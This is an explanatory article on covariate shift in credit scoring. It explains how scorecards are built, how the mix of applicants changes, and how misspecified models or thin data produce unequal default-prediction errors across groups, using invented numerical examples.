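# Covariate Shift and Unequal Errors in Credit Risk Models

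## How credit risk models are built and used

A credit risk model is a formula that uses facts about a person to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay a loan. Lenders use these estimates to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and how much to charge. Statisticians fit the formula to the records of past borrowers, and the lender then applies it to new applicants. If the new applicants differ from the past borrowers, the estimates can be wrong, and more wrong for one group of people than for another. Covariate shift is one such difference, in which the mix of applicants changes but people with the same recorded facts still default at the same rate.

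The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) traces credit scoring to large retail stores and finance companies in the late 1950s. Until then, loan officers had judged each application by experience. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial scoring system in 1958 for a finance company in St. Louis, and their firm's FICO score is now the best known in the United States. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks and card issuers scored their applicants. A scoring model is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to apply to each additional person. It also gives applicants with the same facts the same score, so a mistake in the formula affects all of them, whereas a loan officer's misjudgment might have affected only the applicants that officer reviewed.

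### One application, from form to repayment

Model builders use old accounts, recording what the lender could have known at the start of each one and what the borrower did over the next 18 to 24 months. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main American scores, FICO and VantageScore, as models of default within 24 months, where default typically means falling 90 days behind. The FDIC, a US bank supervisor, says in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text dating from 2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners, that a normal sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, at least 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The most widely used scores are built from far more accounts, sometimes many millions. The builder narrows hundreds of candidate variables to the combination that predicts best, typically eight to fifteen of them.

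Most builders use logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the odds of repaying a weighted sum of those facts:

log(chance of repaying / chance of defaulting) = w0 + w1·x1 + … + wk·xk

They then rescale the sum into points, and the table of points is the scorecard. Suppose a woman applies for a credit card and every applicant starts at 500 points (the numbers here are invented). She has paid on time for two years, which earns 70 points. She is using 60 percent of her available credit, which earns 15; below 50 percent, she would have earned 40. She earns 35 points because her oldest account is six years old, and 20 because she has applied for credit twice in the past year. Her total is 640. A score of 600 means nine repayers for every defaulter, and each additional 40 points doubles those odds. Her odds of repaying are therefore 18 to 1, so her predicted probability of default is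 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent.

The lender compares her total with a cut-off, the score below which it refuses. A simple rule is to lend only when the loan would at least break even on average. If the lender gains g on a loan that is repaid and loses l on one that defaults, a loan with default probability p meets this rule when (1 − p)g ≥ pl, or p ≤ g/(g + l). With $100 to gain and $900 to lose, the limit is 10 percent, which corresponds to 600 points, so she gets her card. In practice, lenders also account for marketing and service costs when they set cut-offs, and some banks have a person review applications that score near the cut-off.

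Many lenders also price loans by score. Their loan officers work from a rate sheet, sometimes a grid with the score along one side and, for a mortgage, the loan's size relative to the home's value along the other. Risk varies widely with the score. In Fair Isaac's own figures, which the Federal Reserve Board reproduces, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people with FICO scores below 520, compared with under 1 percent among those at 760 or above.

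A lender may need two years to learn whether it judged a borrower correctly. The borrower's account can then enter the sample used to build the next model. If the lender tracks repayment for 24 months, even the newest loans in that sample are two years old when the model is fitted.

### Thin files

Scorecards get much of their data from three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which collect records of loans, payments and unpaid bills. Lenders report to them voluntarily, so the records have gaps. Gibbs and colleagues explain that FICO and VantageScore leave out income because the bureaus have not historically collected verified figures for it, though lenders can ask for it on their own forms. Race and sex are absent because US law forbids their use.

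A credit record with few or no entries is called a thin file, and model builders often fit a separate scorecard to such records. If a record holds too little, or nothing recent, the standard models produce no score. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, find that 2.7 percent of American adults had no credit record in December 2020 and a further 9.8 percent had a record without a score, about 32 million people in all. Their work for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, also corrects a much-cited estimate of the share of adults with no record in 2010, from 11.0 percent to 5.8 percent. The earlier data had left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

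Thin or missing files are disproportionately common among young adults, recent immigrants, the recently widowed or divorced, and people who borrow from pawnshops and payday lenders. In the Federal Reserve Board's sample of credit records from 2003, 6.9 percent of non-Hispanic white people had thin files, compared with 9.2 percent of Asian, 12.1 percent of Hispanic and 13.5 percent of Black people. These differences are approximate because the Board could not establish everyone's race, and 37.4 percent of the people whose race was unknown also had thin files. The Board's model did score people with thin files, so these figures are not comparable with the unscored share above. When a file has only one or two entries, it is hard for a model to distinguish careful payers from careless ones.

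### How applicants come to differ from the people behind the model

A scoring system generally works only for borrowers who resemble those its builders used, the Federal Reserve Board warns. Ordinary business erodes that resemblance.

Rejections are one cause of gaps in a lender's data, because the lender never sees how the people it rejected would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court's order to pay a debt. Staff may reject these applicants manually even when the scorecard would have accepted them. The lender then has few or no repayment histories for such people to use in building the next scorecard.

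The population also changes over time without any decision by the lender. According to Kambara and Luce, the number of American adults with a scored record rose from 191 million in 2010 to 225 million in 2020, and their share of all adults rose from 81.6 to 87.5 percent. Population growth explains a little over half of the increase in number. The rest, around 15 million people, is due to the larger share of adults with scored records, and some of these people would have had no close counterparts in the 2010 files used to fit a model.

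A card issuer whose customers have long, clean records may also expand to subprime borrowers, who have damaged credit or low scores. The FDIC tells banks not to rely on models developed solely for prime customers for subprime lending, because the two populations differ so much. A new sales channel can similarly change the mix of borrowers within a single market, because the people most likely to answer an unsolicited card offer are generally the least likely to repay.

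A lender may also buy a score that another company built from data on other lenders' customers. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of US home loans from lenders, recommended FICO scores for judging mortgage applicants. Fair Isaac had fitted those scores to credit records of the general public to predict serious delinquency on any kind of account. Judging mortgage applicants meant using the scores on a narrower population to predict a narrower event, default on a mortgage.

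### Notation and measures of error

X is the covariates, the facts about an applicant that the model uses. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for default within the window and Y = 0 for repayment. A is the applicant's group, defined for example by race, sex or age, whether or not the model uses it. S is the source population, whose data trained the model, and T is the target population, whom the lender now scores. A subscript shows which population a probability refers to, so P_S(Y = 1 | X = x) is the default rate among source borrowers with covariates x, and P_T(Y = 1 | X = x) is the rate among target applicants with the same covariates. The model's predicted probability of default is f(X), and the lender rejects applicants whose f(X) exceeds a cut-off c.

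Four measures describe how well the model serves a group a in the target population:

- Calibration within the group holds when P_T(Y = 1 | f(X) = r, A = a) = r for every prediction r. Of the members with a prediction of 5 percent, 5 percent default.
- The share of good payers refused is P_T(f(X) > c | Y = 0, A = a).
- The share of defaulters approved is P_T(f(X) ≤ c | Y = 1, A = a).
- The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn defaulter from the group as riskier than a randomly drawn non-defaulter, with ties counting half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

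The literature usually calls the two shares false positive and false negative rates, but their meanings depend on how the outcome is coded. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, code repayment as 1, so their false positive is a defaulter who got a loan. When default is coded as 1, a false positive is a good payer who did not get one. The meaning of "equal opportunity" also varies across credit scoring papers. It means equal false positive rates in *The more the merrier* (2025) and equal false negative rates in *Fair Models in Credit* (2023).

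The measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. In a hypothetical example, a model assigns each applicant in two groups of 1,000 a default probability of either 5 or 20 percent, and the cut-off is 10 percent. In both groups, each predicted probability exactly matches the actual default rate among the applicants who receive it.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a prediction of 5% | 800 | 400 |
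| Applicants with a prediction of 20% | 200 | 600 |
| Good payers refused | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Calibration is perfect and AUC is nearly equal between the groups, yet good payers in group 1 are more than three times as likely to be refused. The whole gap arises because more group 1 applicants fall in the riskier band. Unequal refusal rates among good payers therefore do not prove, on their own, that any risk estimate is wrong. AUC, by contrast, can stay the same even when the estimates are wrong. If every prediction for group 1 were tripled, the group's AUC would remain 0.65 because the ranking would not change, but the lender would refuse the entire group.

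Combining the two error rates into one number can hide the gap between groups. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) calculate the group difference in each error rate, subtract one difference from the other, and take half the absolute value, which gives 37 percentage points for the table above. The formula printed in *The more the merrier* adds the differences instead, so they nearly cancel and the result is about 1 point. The 2021 formula can also hide a gap, because the differences offset each other when one group has higher rates of both errors. Reporting the two rates separately is safer.

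### What an error does to the borrower

When a model overestimates someone's risk, the lender refuses credit or charges more for it. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) add that the lender may also set a lower credit limit or demand more guarantees, and that unequal treatment can arise at the first application, at a refinancing, or when a borrower requests a higher limit. A refusal denies someone who would have repaid a chance to improve their position.

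When a model underestimates borrowers' risk, most of them benefit, because they get credit more cheaply than their risk warrants and repay it. Others take on a loan they cannot repay. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann count this as a harm to the borrower as well as to the bank, because the borrower still owes the debt and has more trouble getting credit in the future.

Overestimating and underestimating default risk can cost a lender the same amount but affect borrowers differently. The earlier figures assumed a $100 gain on a good loan, a $900 loss on a bad one and a cut-off of 10 percent. If 100 people have a true default rate of 5 percent and the model predicts 15 percent, the lender refuses them all and forgoes $5,000, and 95 people who would have repaid go without loans. If the true rate is 15 percent and the model predicts 5 percent, the lender approves them all and loses $5,000, while 85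 people repay cheap loans and 15 default. A bank that considers only its profits would have no reason to prefer one error to the other, although the borrowers clearly would.

Both mistakes also affect what the next lender sees. A refused applicant gains no account or payment record, so a thin credit file remains thin. A default can remain on an American credit report for up to seven years.

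## What covariate shift is and how it differs from other changes in the data

Covariate shift between a source population S and a target population T means that two conditions hold together:

P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x) for some x, and P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x) for every x.

Here x and y are particular values of the covariates X and the outcome Y.

Take an invented lender whose model uses one fact, the share of available credit that a person is using. Among past borrowers, 70 percent used less than half and defaulted at 4 percent, and 30 percent used more than half and defaulted at 12 percent. Among new applicants the split is 40 to 60. If the two default rates stay at 4 and 12 percent, this is covariate shift. The overall default rate still rises, from 6.4 to 8.8 percent, because it is an average over the mix:

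P_T(Y = 1) = Σ_x P_S(Y = 1 | x) P_T(x)

A rising default rate is therefore no proof that a model's estimates are out of date.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He was writing about sample surveys and designed experiments in which the observed cases are a different mix from the population of interest. His sentence naming the term mentions only the change in the covariates, but the paper's set-up also keeps the relation between covariates and outcome constant. Some later definitions leave out this condition. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the definitions then in use and found one that requires P(y | x) to change, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. A survey, *Supervised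 Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), defines covariate shift as any change in P(x), whether or not P(y | x) also changes. This omits the condition a lender needs, because the default rates of old borrowers apply to new applicants with the same covariates only if those rates have stayed the same.

### Overlap

The second condition compares people with the same x in both populations, so it applies only where both populations contain such people. Overlap requires every x that occurs in the target to occur in the source as well, so P_S(x) > 0 whenever P_T(x) > 0. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) uses a version that also works for continuous covariates such as income, where any exact value has probability zero. It requires that any set of applicants with probability zero in the source also have probability zero in the target.

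Tasche also points out that covariate shift holds trivially when overlap fails completely. If no target applicant has a counterpart in the source, there are no source default rates for similar applicants that could differ from the target's. A lender that moved entirely from prime to subprime customers could correctly call the change covariate shift, but it would learn nothing about its new customers from its old loans.

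In practice overlap is a matter of degree. Three past borrowers with a County Court Judgment are enough to satisfy the formula, but if one of them defaulted, the lender would estimate a 33 percent default rate for all such applicants. The past data can also cover a value of x but leave out some of the people who share it. For example, a lender may have thousands of old loans to people with thin credit files but none to recent immigrants.

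### Label, concept and demographic shift

The same notation covers the other changes that people confuse with covariate shift:

- Label shift: P_S(y) ≠ P_T(y), while P_S(x | y) = P_T(x | y). There are more defaulters or fewer, but defaulters have the same mix of recorded facts as earlier defaulters, and repayers the same mix as earlier repayers.
- Concept shift: P_S(y | x) ≠ P_T(y | x) for some x. People with the same recorded facts now default at a different rate.
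- Demographic shift: P_S(a) ≠ P_T(a), while P_S(x, y | a) = P_T(x, y | a). The groups' shares of the population change, and within each group everything stays as it was.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases in which P(x) stays fixed. They thought simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y | x) were rarer and so hard as to be impossible to solve. In lending, both distributions often change together, so it is more practical to use the term for any change in P(y | x).

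On that broader use, label shift is one kind of concept shift. Write π for the overall default rate, and odds(x) for the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment at x. Bayes' rule then gives

odds_T(x) = k · odds_S(x), where k = [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)].

Label shift multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor. If the overall default rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, that factor is about 2.1. The card applicant with 640 points, whose chance of default was 5.3 percent, now has a chance of 10.5 percent, which exceeds the lender's 10 percent limit. The scorecard still ranks people as well as it did, so its AUC is unchanged. The lender could correct for the shift by subtracting about 43 points from every score.

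The formula also shows why covariate shift and label shift almost never occur together. Unless k equals 1, P(y | x) changes wherever default is neither impossible nor certain. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that both can occur when the covariates fully determine the label, but no credit file comes close to determining whether a borrower will default.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift or label shift is the natural model for credit. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie covariate shift to problems in which the covariates cause the outcome, and label shift to problems in which the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, put credit scoring in the first class. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional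 Prior Probability Shift*, instead assume label shift within each group, so P(y | a) changes while P(x | y, a) stays fixed. One of their examples is economic conditions that raise loan defaults more in some groups than in others.

Neither picture fits a credit file well. Heavy debt can cause a default, but a payment missed last year mostly shares a cause with next year's default, such as unsteady income, rather than causing it. The definitions above don't depend on what causes what, and a lender can check them against its loans.

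### Models that leave out the group

Demographic shift looks harmless, since nobody's behaviour changes. Whether it is harmless depends on which facts the model uses. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this kind of shift as a change of weights in a mixture of subpopulations, and the same idea applies at each value of x. The default rate among people with covariates x is an average over the groups they belong to:

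P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | x, a) P(a | x)

Under demographic shift P(x, y | a) is fixed for each group, so P(y | x, a) is fixed too. A model that uses both X and A therefore faces covariate shift and nothing worse. The weights P(a | x) do change, however, because each group's share of the people at x depends on its share of the whole population. For two groups, subtracting the source average from the target average leaves

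P_T(Y = 1 | x) − P_S(Y = 1 | x) = [P_T(A = 1 | x) − P_S(A = 1 | x)] × [P(Y = 1 | x, A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | x, A = 0)].

The right-hand side is zero only if group 1's share at x has stayed the same or the two groups default at the same rate at x. Otherwise there is concept shift for a group-blind model, even though neither group's behaviour has changed. So the same change in the population can be covariate shift for a lender whose model includes group membership and concept shift for a lender whose model leaves it out.

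In a hypothetical example, thin-file applicants are either newcomers to the country or young locals. Their recorded facts are identical because their files contain almost nothing, and the model does not use newcomer status.

| | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' share | 20% | 60% |
| Newcomers' default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Young locals' default rate | 15% | 15% |
| Pooled default rate | 13% | 9% |
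| Error for newcomers if the model predicts the pooled rate | 8 points too high | 4 points too high |
| Error for young locals if the model predicts the pooled rate | 2 points too low | 6 points too low |

A model fitted to the old applicants predicts 13 percent for everyone. That is 4 points too high on average for the new applicants, so the lender refits the model and gets 9 percent, which matches their average rate. The refitted model still overstates newcomers' risk by 4 points, and it understates young locals' risk by 6, three times as much as the old model did. Because the two groups' true rates are 10 points apart, the errors of any single estimate for both groups must also be 10 points apart.

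With the earlier limit of 10 percent, the old model refuses all these applicants and the refitted one accepts them all. If a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $900, loans to newcomers earn an average of $50 each and loans to young locals lose an average of $50. The lender earns an average of $10 per loan overall and sees no obvious sign of trouble. Adding a covariate that explains the difference between the groups, perhaps a newcomer's repayment record from the country they left, would help more than another refit.

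### Dropping or coarsening covariates

Group membership is only one example of information that a model can lack. Tasche proves a general result about dropping covariates, or merging their values, when covariate shift holds for the full set. Covariate shift still holds for every target population that satisfies overlap if and only if the remaining covariates are "sufficient", meaning that they give the same default probabilities in the source population as the full set. For a group-blind model, the condition is P_S(y | x, a) = P_S(y | x), which means that once x is known, group membership doesn't change the default probability in the source population.

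The newcomers show why the condition is necessary. Suppose the target population consists only of newcomers. Given the full facts, their risk is the same as in the source, so covariate shift holds. If newcomer status is left out, covariate shift fails, because newcomers default at a rate of 5 percent rather than the pooled rate of 13 percent. The same argument applies to any other subset of borrowers defined by the full facts.

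A lender that knows its borrowers' groups can check sufficiency on its old loans before any shift occurs. If adding A changes the estimates, the group-blind model is vulnerable to changes in group shares. That vulnerability may never matter, because the theorem concerns every possible target, and covariate shift can still hold for a particular one without sufficiency, for instance if group shares at each x stay the same.

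Scorecards also lose information by sorting continuous variables into bands. Suppose one band covers everyone who uses more than half of their available credit. Within it, people near 60 percent usage default at a rate of 8 percent, and people near 90 percent usage default at a rate of 16 percent. If the two groups are equally common, the band's default rate is 12 percent. If the heavier users grow to three quarters of the band, its rate rises to 14 percent. This change is covariate shift if the model uses exact usage as the covariate, but concept shift if it uses the band. Tasche shows that an informative continuous covariate can never be sufficient once a modeller has reduced it to two bands.

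Under label shift, if P(x | y) is fixed for the full set of covariates, it is also fixed for any subset. The corresponding assumption for covariate shift, that P(y | x) is fixed, can fail when a variable is left out. Occasionally, though, leaving a variable out helps. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) looks for a subset of features whose relation to the outcome is stable, and covariate shift is the special case in which the full set has a stable relation to the outcome.

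### Does the same file mean the same risk everywhere?

Research on fairness under distribution shift often assumes covariate shift. Of the 26 methods that *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists, 11 address covariate shift alone and two address concept shift alone. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the usual justification with a lending example. They believe that the probability of repaying, given the full covariates, should be the same in areas A and B, even though area A has fewer female loan applicants.

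"Full" can mean two things here. If the covariates include everything that affects repayment, even how well the local employer is doing, the claim is close to true by definition, but no lender has such data. If they include only the fields in a lender's file, it is quite a strong factual claim. FICO and VantageScore, for example, do not use income. People with identical credit records can differ in income, savings, job security and family help, and the typical levels of these can vary from town to town.

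Rezaei and colleagues do not test the claim in their German credit experiments, because they sampled the source and target sets from one dataset according to the covariates, which keeps P(y | x) the same by construction. They include group membership among the covariates, so their version avoids the group-blind problem. They also acknowledge that the assumption fits cases where no unobserved cause affects both the covariates and the outcome.

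The best evidence against the claim comes from census and traffic records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They then divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to the changed mix of covariates and a part due to changed outcomes at the same covariates. To separate the two, they compared outcomes on a common population, weighted towards covariates that occur in both places. In 169 comparisons accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and in 87.2 percent of these, changed outcomes accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives a rounder 80 percent.)

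One case from Liu and colleagues resembles a lender's problem. A model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 was right 81.7 percent of the time there and 71.4 percent of the time in Puerto Rico. A change in the relation between people's circumstances and their income accounted for 89 percent of the loss. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for English language, the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in that relation was due to the missing covariate.

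Covariate shift accounted for most of the loss in some comparisons. When a model of public health coverage moved from 2010 data to 2017 data, changed outcomes explained only 13 percent of a 6.4-point loss. When the researchers resampled Californians so that the source was mostly young and the target mostly older, changed outcomes explained none of an 11.2-point loss. The resampled case is artificial and the health coverage comparison covers a single pair of years, but both fit the idea that unrecorded conditions vary less within a place than between places.

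The 87.2 percent figure is a limited guide to lending because none of the data concern loans. Liu and colleagues also counted only the comparisons with large losses of accuracy, so the figure does not measure how often concept shift occurs among all changes of population.

They also report a result more favourable to the claim. In five standard datasets, they trained a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. It made only a few more errors than the best model trained for the smaller group, and they conclude that the relation between covariates and outcome largely carries over. But they measured only whether each classification was right or wrong. By that measure, the newcomers example would show no problem, because the most accurate yes-or-no prediction for both groups is "will repay". A lender that sets prices and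 cut-offs by probability also needs to test whether the predicted probabilities are accurate for each group.

The claim is therefore a poor starting assumption across regions or countries. It is more plausible for one lender in one market over a short period, but it still needs checking.

### Hard cases in lending

The direct check is to wait until defaults are known, then compare old and new borrowers with the same x by dividing the new odds of default by the old. Under covariate shift, this ratio is 1 for every x. Under label shift, the ratio is a constant other than 1, and the distribution of x stays the same among repayers and among defaulters. Any other pattern is a different kind of concept shift. With a 24-month default window, the lender must wait about two years for the full results, and because of selective labels, the check covers only people the lender approved.

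Qian and colleagues give rising wages as an example of covariate shift, writing that an old model that rates people by income may slowly fail as pay goes up, but this description fits concept shift at least as well. Suppose wages and prices both rise by a quarter. Someone who earned $40,000 now earns $50,000 and can afford exactly what they could before. If risk depends on buying power, people earning $50,000 now default at the rate that people earning $40,000 used to, so P(y | x) has changed for income in dollars. For income adjusted for prices, neither the distribution nor its relation to default has changed. The mix of real incomes shifts only if pay rises faster than prices, and the relation between real income and default could then stay the same. To tell which kind of shift occurred, a lender would compare default rates in the two periods at equal dollar incomes, and again at equal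 real incomes.

A recession is harder to describe as covariate shift. An application form records the job a person has when applying, and the layoff comes later, so people with the same x default more often. Qian and colleagues therefore class a sudden change in the economy as concept shift. It might be the special case of label shift if the extra defaulters resembled the usual ones. But layoffs also hit people with spotless records, which would raise the odds of default by a larger factor in the good score bands than in the bad ones. The ratio of new to old odds in each band, calculated separately by group, would show which had happened. A modeller could add the unemployment rate to X and call the recession covariate shift, but if the training data come only from years of 4 percent unemployment, they don't overlap with a year of 9 percent.

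When a lender enters a new country, more than one condition usually fails. Credit bureaus there record different things, so some files will have no counterpart in the old data. Even where files look alike, different bankruptcy laws and welfare systems can give them different default rates. The lender cannot tell whether they do from old loans, however many it has. It needs outcomes from the new country, and Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation sample from the target population helps considerably. If default rates differ at the same x, the Puerto Rico case suggests looking for a missing covariate before discarding the old data.

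Looser underwriting can cause covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which rule the lender relaxed. If the lender lowers the cut-off from 600 points to 560, it admits borrowers whose recorded facts it previously screened out. This changes P(x), and overlap is weak because the lender has few old loans to such people. If it stops asking for payslips, a recorded income of $40,000 is no longer verified, so borrowers with the same x may be riskier, which is concept shift. Qian and colleagues also class changes in loan policy as concept shift, because a new interest rate can alter the risk of the same borrower. If the model includes the interest rate as a covariate, that change would be covariate shift, provided the old loans covered similar rates. To distinguish the two, the lender can check the default rate among new borrowers who would have passed the old rules. If it matches the old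 rate at the same x, only the mix has changed.

Payment holidays distort first the recorded outcome and then the covariates, with opposite effects on the default rate at a given x. Suppose a lender lets borrowers skip payments for six months and reports their accounts as up to date. During the holiday, recorded defaults fall at every x because the lender has stopped counting missed payments, and a model trained on those months will underestimate risk. Afterwards, "no missed payments in the past year" covers both borrowers who paid and borrowers who took the holiday. Suppose the payers default at 4 percent, as people with clean records did before, and the holiday-takers at 14 percent. If holiday-takers hold a fifth of the clean records, the default rate for a clean record rises to 6 percent. A lender that recorded who took a holiday can check whether the payers still default at 4 percent,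 but a lender that sees only the bureau's record cannot. If they do, the old relation still holds for them, and holiday status is the missing covariate.

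## How covariate shift produces unequal errors between groups

A shift in the mix of applicants does not always make a model wrong. Suppose the model has the right form, meaning that some setting of its weights, θ*, gives the true default rate at every x. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that θ* is then the best setting for every population. Compare it with any other setting θ at a single value of x:

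E[log p_θ*(Y | x)] − E[log p_θ(Y | x)] ≥ 0

Here p_θ(Y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the borrower's actual outcome. Logistic regression chooses the weights that maximize the average logarithm of this probability. At each x, forecasting the true default rate gives the highest expected log probability. A population's score averages this quantity over its values of x, so θ*, which is best at each x, is also best for old borrowers, new applicants, or any one group of those applicants.

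A lender with enough old loans, varied enough to determine each weight, will estimate θ* closely. Its predictions then match actual default rates at each x, however much the mix of applicants has changed. They are also calibrated within each group if people with the same x default at the same rate in every group. The lender does not need to adjust for the shift. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, once the sample is large enough, no method can beat an ordinary fit to the old data by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

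When the form is wrong or the data are thin, some predictions will be off, and groups can suffer unequally. Write m(x) for the true default rate at x, f(x) for the prediction, and p_T(x | a) for the distribution of covariates within group a of the target population. The group's average error is

E_a = ∫ [f(x) − m(x)] p_T(x | a) dx

A positive value means that the model overstates the group's risk. The error at each x has two parts. If f∞ is the model that the same method would fit to an unlimited number of old loans, then

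f(x) − m(x) = [f∞(x) − m(x)] + [f(x) − f∞(x)]

The first bracket is the error of form, which more loans of the same kind leave untouched. The second is sampling error, which shrinks as loans accumulate. Subtracting one group's average error from another's gives

E_1 − E_0 = ∫ [f(x) − m(x)] [p_T(x | 1) − p_T(x | 0)] dx

So the average errors of two groups can differ only if the model is wrong somewhere and the groups have different mixes of covariates.

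### A model of the wrong form

A hypothetical lender sorts borrowers into three risk bands, numbered from 1 (highest risk) to 3 (lowest), and fits a straight line to their default rates by least squares. The line is misspecified because the true default rate falls by 10 percentage points from band 1 to band 2 but by only 2 from band 2 to band 3. The new applicants belong to two groups, with most of group M in band 2 and most of group H in band 1.

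| | True default rate | Line's prediction | Old borrowers | Group M | Group H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk band | 20% | 16.4% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Middle band | 10% | 11.8% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Low-risk band | 8% | 7.3% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Average error of the line | | | 0 | 1.0 point too high | 1.7 points too low |

Least squares makes the errors cancel across the old borrowers, so the predicted and actual default rates in the training data are both 10 percent. The errors no longer cancel when the mix changes, because group M has many people in the band where the line is too high and group H has many where it is too low. If both groups had kept the old borrowers' mix, the average error would be zero in each. Adding a million loans in the old proportions would not change the line or the 2.7-point gap.

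Shimodaira argued in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that a misspecified model has no single best version. The best-fitting line depends on how the borrowers are distributed over x. Here, only a tenth of the old borrowers are in the high-risk band, so the line can miss that band by 3.6 points with little effect on the overall fit. Shimodaira showed that when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best approach is to weight each old observation by the ratio of target density to source density at its x. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between these weights and equal weights, which are best when the model is correct. Ge and colleagues add that in some misspecified cases the unweighted fit never reaches the best version for the target population, however much data it has, while the weighted fit does.

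Even the best line for the new applicants has different average errors for the two groups. If half the applicants belong to each group, that line predicts default rates of 18.9, 11.4 and 4.0 percent for the three bands. These predictions are right on average across all applicants, but 0.6 points too high for group M and 0.6 points too low for group H. Another line, predicting 20.8, 10.8 and 0.8 percent, would be right on average for both groups, but only by understating the low-risk band's default rate by 7.2 points. A group's average error can therefore be zero while many of its members have badly wrong estimates.

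Estimating a separate default rate for each band removes the gap entirely, because with enough loans the predictions are right for everyone. Most scorecards already do this within a single variable by giving each band its own points, but they can make a similar mistake across variables because they add the points together. Suppose heavy card use raises default risk much more for someone with a one-year credit history than for someone with a ten-year history. A scorecard without a term for that combination will understate the risk of some applicants and overstate that of others. If a shift brings in many young applicants, understated risk becomes more common among them.

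### Too few similar borrowers

A model with a separate default rate for each risk band has the right form, but the lender needs enough loans in each band to estimate the rates. With 1,000 old loans in the proportions above, 100 are in the high-risk band, and the estimate of its 20 percent default rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points. If 24 of those borrowers default instead of 20, the model will overstate the risk of every high-risk applicant by 4 points. This alone adds 2.4 points to group H's average error and 0.4 points to group M's.

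Across all three bands, the typical (root-mean-square) size of a group's average error is 2.4 points for group H and 1.3 for group M. With 100,000 loans, these figures fall to 0.24 and 0.13. More data shrinks this gap, unlike the one produced by the straight line. The direction of the error is due to chance, but the lender applies one fitted model to everyone, so the same chance error affects the whole group.

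A more flexible form can increase error when loans are scarce. With 500 loans, the typical error for group H is 3.5 points with separate rates and 3.2 with the straight line, whose estimate for the high-risk band varies less because it also uses data from the larger bands. With 10,000 loans, the typical error is 0.8 points with separate rates and 1.8 with the straight line. A lender choosing a form for a small group has to weigh the predictable error of the straight line against the random error of separate rates.

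Ge and colleagues give a general formula for the cost of scarce data when the form is right. Up to constants and logarithms, the extra loss in the target population is

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source observations and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I_S measures how precisely the source data determine the model's weights, and I_T measures how much mistakes in those weights cost in the target. In a linear regression with d independent covariates, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, the trace equals ‖α‖² + σ²d, where α holds the covariates' means in the target and σ² is their variance there.

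A lender can apply the formula to one group at a time by treating that group as the target. With ten covariates, the trace is 10 for a group that resembles the old borrowers. The trace is 20 for a group that has the same spread but whose average is one standard deviation from the old borrowers' average on every covariate, so the same model has about twice the extra loss in that group.

A logistic regression example shows that covariate shift can produce unequal errors between groups even when the shift concerns facts unrelated to default. A fitted model gives such facts small weights by chance. These weights add little error for people who resemble the borrowers used to fit the model, but the error grows as a population differs more from those borrowers.

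Lack of overlap is a more serious problem. Suppose the lender has never lent to anyone in the high-risk band. A straight line through the other two rates, 10 and 8 percent, predicts 12 percent for the missing band, where the true rate is 20. The line underestimates risk by an average of 4.8 percentage points for group H and 0.8 for group M. The error cannot be detected from old loans, because the line fits them perfectly, and more loans in the same two bands will not change the line. A model that estimates each band's rate separately has no estimate for the missing band, which at least makes the problem visible.

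In theory, a model with the right functional form can predict well in a region where it has no training data. In the logistic example of Ge and colleagues, the source covariates lie on a sphere and the target covariates lie on the same sphere moved sideways. The two populations have almost no points in common, but an ordinary fit to the source data still works on the target. However, a lender cannot use old loans to confirm that the form is right in a region that contains none of them.

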